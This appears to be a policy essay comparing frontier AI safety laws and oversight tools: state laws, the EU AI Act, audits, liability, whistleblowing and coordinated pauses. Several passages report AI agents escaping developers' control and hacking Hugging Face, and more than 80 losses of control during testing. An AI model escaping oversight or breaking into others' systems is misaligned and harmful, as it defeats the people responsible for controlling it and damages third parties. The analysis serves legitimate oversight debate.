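California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 closely tracks California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU AI Act imposes its own duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and they can follow its code of practice as one way to comply.

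| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
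| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025, with fines a year later | Without undue delay | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The details for Illinois come from the law firm Latham & Watkins and from Illinois Senate Democrats. California also requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the National Law Review. Internal use matters because the most capable models may never be released to the public.

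SB 53, California's first AI safety law, did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, now calls its narrow scope a mistake (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had previously opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

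California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation anyway and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases its claims on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance.

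The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control. It also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped in the weeks before the hack. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI disclosed the hack in July and has since extended its monitoring.

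A claim about misleading assurances addresses the compliance gap, so a company that had promised nothing would be harder to sue on those grounds. The nuisance claim addresses the danger itself and could succeed whatever OpenAI had promised. California is also asking for an injunction, and a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than any fine.

### Whether the deadlines improved the frameworks

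In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The other four companies in its index, all based outside the United States, had no full public framework. This suggests the laws had some effect, but all five American companies already had frameworks before California passed its law. Mistral may have one that the public can't see, because the EU code lets companies give their frameworks to regulators and publish only a summary where necessary.

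More complete frameworks weren't necessarily stronger. The institute found that they still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority, and four of the five companies had weakened their pause pledges.

A law that makes companies keep their own promises could encourage this. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* notes that SB 53 simply requires large developers to write and commit to their own plan. The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows a company to be fined for breaking its own framework but sets no minimum for what the company must promise in it.

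Northmoor, the invented company, promised eight precautions and took five. If each of the three broken promises counts as one violation, California could fine it up to $3 million. Northmoor could avoid the fine by taking the three missing precautions or by deleting them from its framework. Deleting them is much cheaper, but the law would require Northmoor to publish its reasons within 30 days.

The fines are also too small to make an expensive precaution worthwhile. Three months of work by 150 engineers might cost $38 million. If the state had a 50 percent chance of catching a company that skipped this work, the fine would have to exceed $76 million for complying to be cheaper. The EU's fines could reach that level, since 3 percent of $20 billion in revenue is $600 million.

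Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than eight weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the theory that such laws reward weaker promises, but Anthropic gave other reasons. It had also published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, so the state might not have been able to enforce the pledge. Keeping voluntary promises in a separate document lets a company make ambitious ones without risking a fine, but then nobody can enforce them.

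Legislators could avoid the problem by setting minimum precautions. The EU code partly does this by having companies define and justify how much systemic risk they will accept, which addresses the commitment gap. One objection is that fixed requirements go out of date quickly. California deliberately left the details to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but says the state needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller incident reports, and has yet to deal with AI that automates its own development.

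Cost to small firms is a weaker objection to these laws, because the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Industry influence is a more serious concern. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that, after lobbying by technology companies, legislators weakened SB 53 and gave up safety and liability provisions.

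### Outside audits

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work as intended. Developers must publish the audit reports, but with redactions.

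The trade group TechNet objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to the Daily Herald. State representative Daniel Didech replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could both do the audits, Rewind 93.5 reported. TechNet's objection is hard to dismiss because an accountant can confirm that a company ran a test for biological weapons, but judging whether the test was any good takes a different kind of expert.

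Illinois auditors will check whether a company complies with the law, which largely means following a framework the company wrote itself. They can therefore reveal a compliance gap but not a commitment gap. The first audits are more than a year away, and Anthropic has already met its threshold for automated AI research.

#### The White House accord

Federal policy has moved faster but has less force. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an AI safety accord. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). It also calls for internal controls, internal monitoring and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald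 Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord had no dates at first. On December 3 the White House announced these, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

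- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

Oddly, the companies are due to hire auditors under the accord a month before their internal standards have to exist. Because the standards are internal, auditors at Meta and OpenAI may check different things. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The accord's other deadlines still make it easier to check than most of the 2023 White House commitments, since outsiders will soon be able to ask each company who its auditor is.

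#### Independence when the company pays

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to report favorable results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Those firms systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

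For AI companies, similar independence would probably require at least the following:

- Someone other than the company chooses the auditor, or the company has to explain publicly why it replaced one.
- The fee doesn't depend on the findings, and the auditor sells the company nothing else.
- The auditor can examine unreleased models and internal records.
- The auditor can publish its conclusions, and someone other than the company decides whether a redaction is justified.

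METR's investigation of Anthropic met some of these conditions. METR took no payment and had unusual access, but Anthropic decided what to redact. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few organizations have the necessary skills, and their staff move between employers. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one author has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise but also make regulators and auditors more likely to share the companies' assumptions.

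Government oversight can also lack independence. Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, so a board of presidential appointees would not necessarily be more independent than an auditor the company pays.

Whether an audit narrows the total gap depends on what happens after a bad result. Outside certification had no discernible effect on pollution from chemical plants.

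### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, whether or not the company promised to prevent that harm. It therefore addresses the whole gap between leaders' beliefs and the company's practices, and doesn't reward the company for promising less. It also leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which usually knows most about its own models.

Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets runs a 1 percent yearly risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, but the company can expect to pay at most $1 billion a year (1 percent of $100 billion). It therefore has a financial reason to spend only about a hundredth of what the risk would justify on safety. Liability gives no incentive to prevent human extinction, since nobody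 would be left to sue.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making companies pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic. If a hack caused $5 million in damage, and one in 100,000 similar failures would cause $10 trillion in damage, the extra payment would be $100 million. But nobody knows the odds, and if they were one in a million, the payment would be only $10 million. American courts also rarely allow punitive damages of more than nine times the actual harm, which would be $45 million here.

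Insurance could narrow the gap if insurers charged careless companies more or refused to cover them. But insurers must be able to estimate the risk and pay the claim, and Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers are more likely to improve precautions against ordinary hacks and leaks. If AI companies had to pay for one another's accidents, as American reactor owners do, they would have a reason to inspect their rivals. Their combined assets would still limit what victims could recover.

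State AI laws add little to the threat of private lawsuits. SB 53 doesn't let members of the public sue a company for breaking it, and Illinois legislators added a similar provision to SB 315. Victims can still sue under ordinary negligence law if they can show that a company's carelessness harmed them.

### Securities law and candor

A company that sells shares can also be liable to investors for what it tells them about risks. Courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. Securities law therefore encourages corrections like the one Anthropic made to its prospectus in November, when it admitted that its research had already accelerated once without the company noticing until afterward. METR's investigation, then nearly complete, may also have prompted the correction.

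This law mainly brings what executives say closer to what they know. It doesn't require any precautions, so a company can comply by accurately telling investors that its product might kill everyone.

Enforcement is uncertain too. The head of enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission says his lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. But Hodgkins, in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, describes a drastic decline in the agency's overall enforcement activity. Investors can still bring their own lawsuits.

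Delaware's Caremark doctrine also lets shareholders sue directors who fail to oversee a company's most important risks. Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reports that no final Delaware decision has yet applied it to AI governance. Directors would struggle to argue that they didn't know about a danger described in their company's prospectus, but shareholders would usually have to prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness.

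Holding companies liable for their statements about risk can discourage honest ones. In its suit against OpenAI, California cites the company's long record of warning about AI-powered cyberattacks, its admission of more than 80 losses of control, and a warning from current and former employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that the company should warn less, investigate less and write less down.

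SB 53 reduces this problem slightly. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those a company makes reasonably and in good faith. Legislators could go further and copy American aviation, where pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can often avoid penalties. That protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI version would need similar limits, or companies could escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it.

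### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can reveal both broken promises and dangers their company never promised to prevent. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a way to anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The law firm Steptoe notes that employees who suffer retaliation can sue, and those who win can recover attorney's fees.

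The law's weakness is that it protects only "covered" employees. Latham & Watkins explain that these are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted. An engineer who trains models and notices that colleagues skipped a safety test may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report illegal conduct, but building a dangerous model may be legal.

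SB 53 also protects reports only to certain people, mainly managers with the authority to act, the attorney general and federal authorities. It probably would not have protected Jacob Coxon's posts on X, both because of his job and because he addressed the public. Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, was more likely to be covered because he worked on safety, but METR is not a government authority. Adding accredited outside evaluators to the list would help, provided the law still let companies punish careless leaks of model weights or dangerous research.

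Illinois will add duties for handling internal reports. A rise in reports, followed by changes in practice, would be a useful sign that such laws work. A lack of reports could mean that staff have no concerns or that they don't trust the reporting channel.

### Public ratings

The Future of Life Institute hopes that low grades will embarrass companies into improving. There is some evidence that companies have changed their practices after its ratings. In July 2025 the institute criticized every company it rated except OpenAI for not publishing a full whistleblowing policy, and a year later Anthropic had published one too. Meta answered the institute's survey and published a more detailed safety framework before its grade rose in 2026.

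Neither case shows that the ratings caused the change. California's law had meanwhile required companies to set up reporting channels and publish frameworks, and Meta had new leadership. No other company's score improved in that edition. Companies that don't depend on a reputation for safety have little to lose from a bad grade.

The 2026 recommendations offer a better test because some go beyond what the laws require. The institute advised OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer. If the companies did these things and credited the index, that would be good evidence that the index influenced them. The institute could learn even more by publishing a random selection of its recommendations and comparing how often companies adopted the published and unpublished ones. A company might still make only the easiest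 changes that raise its grade, such as rewriting a policy.

### Verified joint restraint

Joint restraint is the most direct way to ease competitive pressure, because no company would have to fall behind. It could make expensive precautions feasible, including a long halt to training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis have all backed the option of a coordinated pause.

The Future of Life Institute found that AI leaders' support for a pause was heavily conditional. A pause would require several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to stop first, and the proposals didn't settle what would trigger or end a pause or who would decide.

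#### Choosing a trigger

A pause could begin when AI speeds up AI research by an agreed amount. But METR's estimate for Anthropic was too uncertain to show whether the pace of research had doubled. If the trigger were a doubling, a company that wanted to continue and an inspector who wanted it to stop could both cite the same data.

A serious incident, such as a model breaking into another organization's systems, would be easier to recognize. But companies that searched their records carefully would trigger more pauses, which would discourage searching. An agreement could reduce this problem by giving inspectors access to the records, or by requiring a short automatic pause while outsiders investigated.

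#### Checking that everyone has stopped

Inspectors could monitor large training runs relatively easily, because these need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Research into better methods is harder to monitor, since it can be done in smaller experiments spread across many machines. Yet many of the people calling for restraint fear the automation of this research most. To monitor it, inspectors might have to work inside the companies, as METR did at Anthropic, and each company would worry about its secrets reaching rivals.

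Countries face the same difficulty, and they trust each other less than companies do. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China, where developers release capable models that anyone can download. A pause cannot recall models that have already been released. The OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. If he is right, giving governments control of the pace may just move the race from companies to states.

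#### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed to delay their next models, customers could argue that the companies had conspired to avoid competing. A safety motive may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would make buildings less safe.

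Some forms of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Companies can usually share information about a security flaw, and each can announce its own pause policy without consulting the others. They can also jointly ask the government for a law that slows them all down. The Justice Department can say in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though private plaintiffs could still sue. An explicit exemption passed by Congress would be safer for the companies but could also protect agreements that mainly keep prices high or newcomers out. A narrow exemption could require a government official to approve each pause, publish the reasons and set an end date.

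The White House accord contains no mechanism for slowing down. The closest thing to verified restraint so far is Amodei's invitation to outside evaluators to monitor Anthropic's pace.

### Corporate structures that protect a mission

Anthropic and OpenAI both have legal structures that are supposed to keep investors from overriding the company's mission. These structures are meant to narrow the total gap by giving power to people who don't profit directly from a release.

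Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that trustees with no shares in the company could choose a majority of its board. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust is not publicly known to have blocked a major decision. It was already in place when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, but the trustees may have agreed with the change, so this is weak evidence of whether they would resist management.

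Both companies are also public benefit corporations, but the public can't sue their directors for putting profit first. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the company's stated purpose.

OpenAI's structure has had a much harder test. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Many employees were about to sell shares at a high price, so they had a financial reason to want him back, though they may also have thought the board had treated him unfairly.

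The dispute wasn't clearly about safety, but it showed that a board can have full legal authority to remove a chief executive and still be unable to do it. A board that tried to stop a profitable release could face the same threat from staff. Its position would be stronger if it had explained its reasons and if employees had agreed beforehand on what would justify stopping a release.

When OpenAI reorganized in 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. California's lawsuit names both the foundation and the company as defendants.
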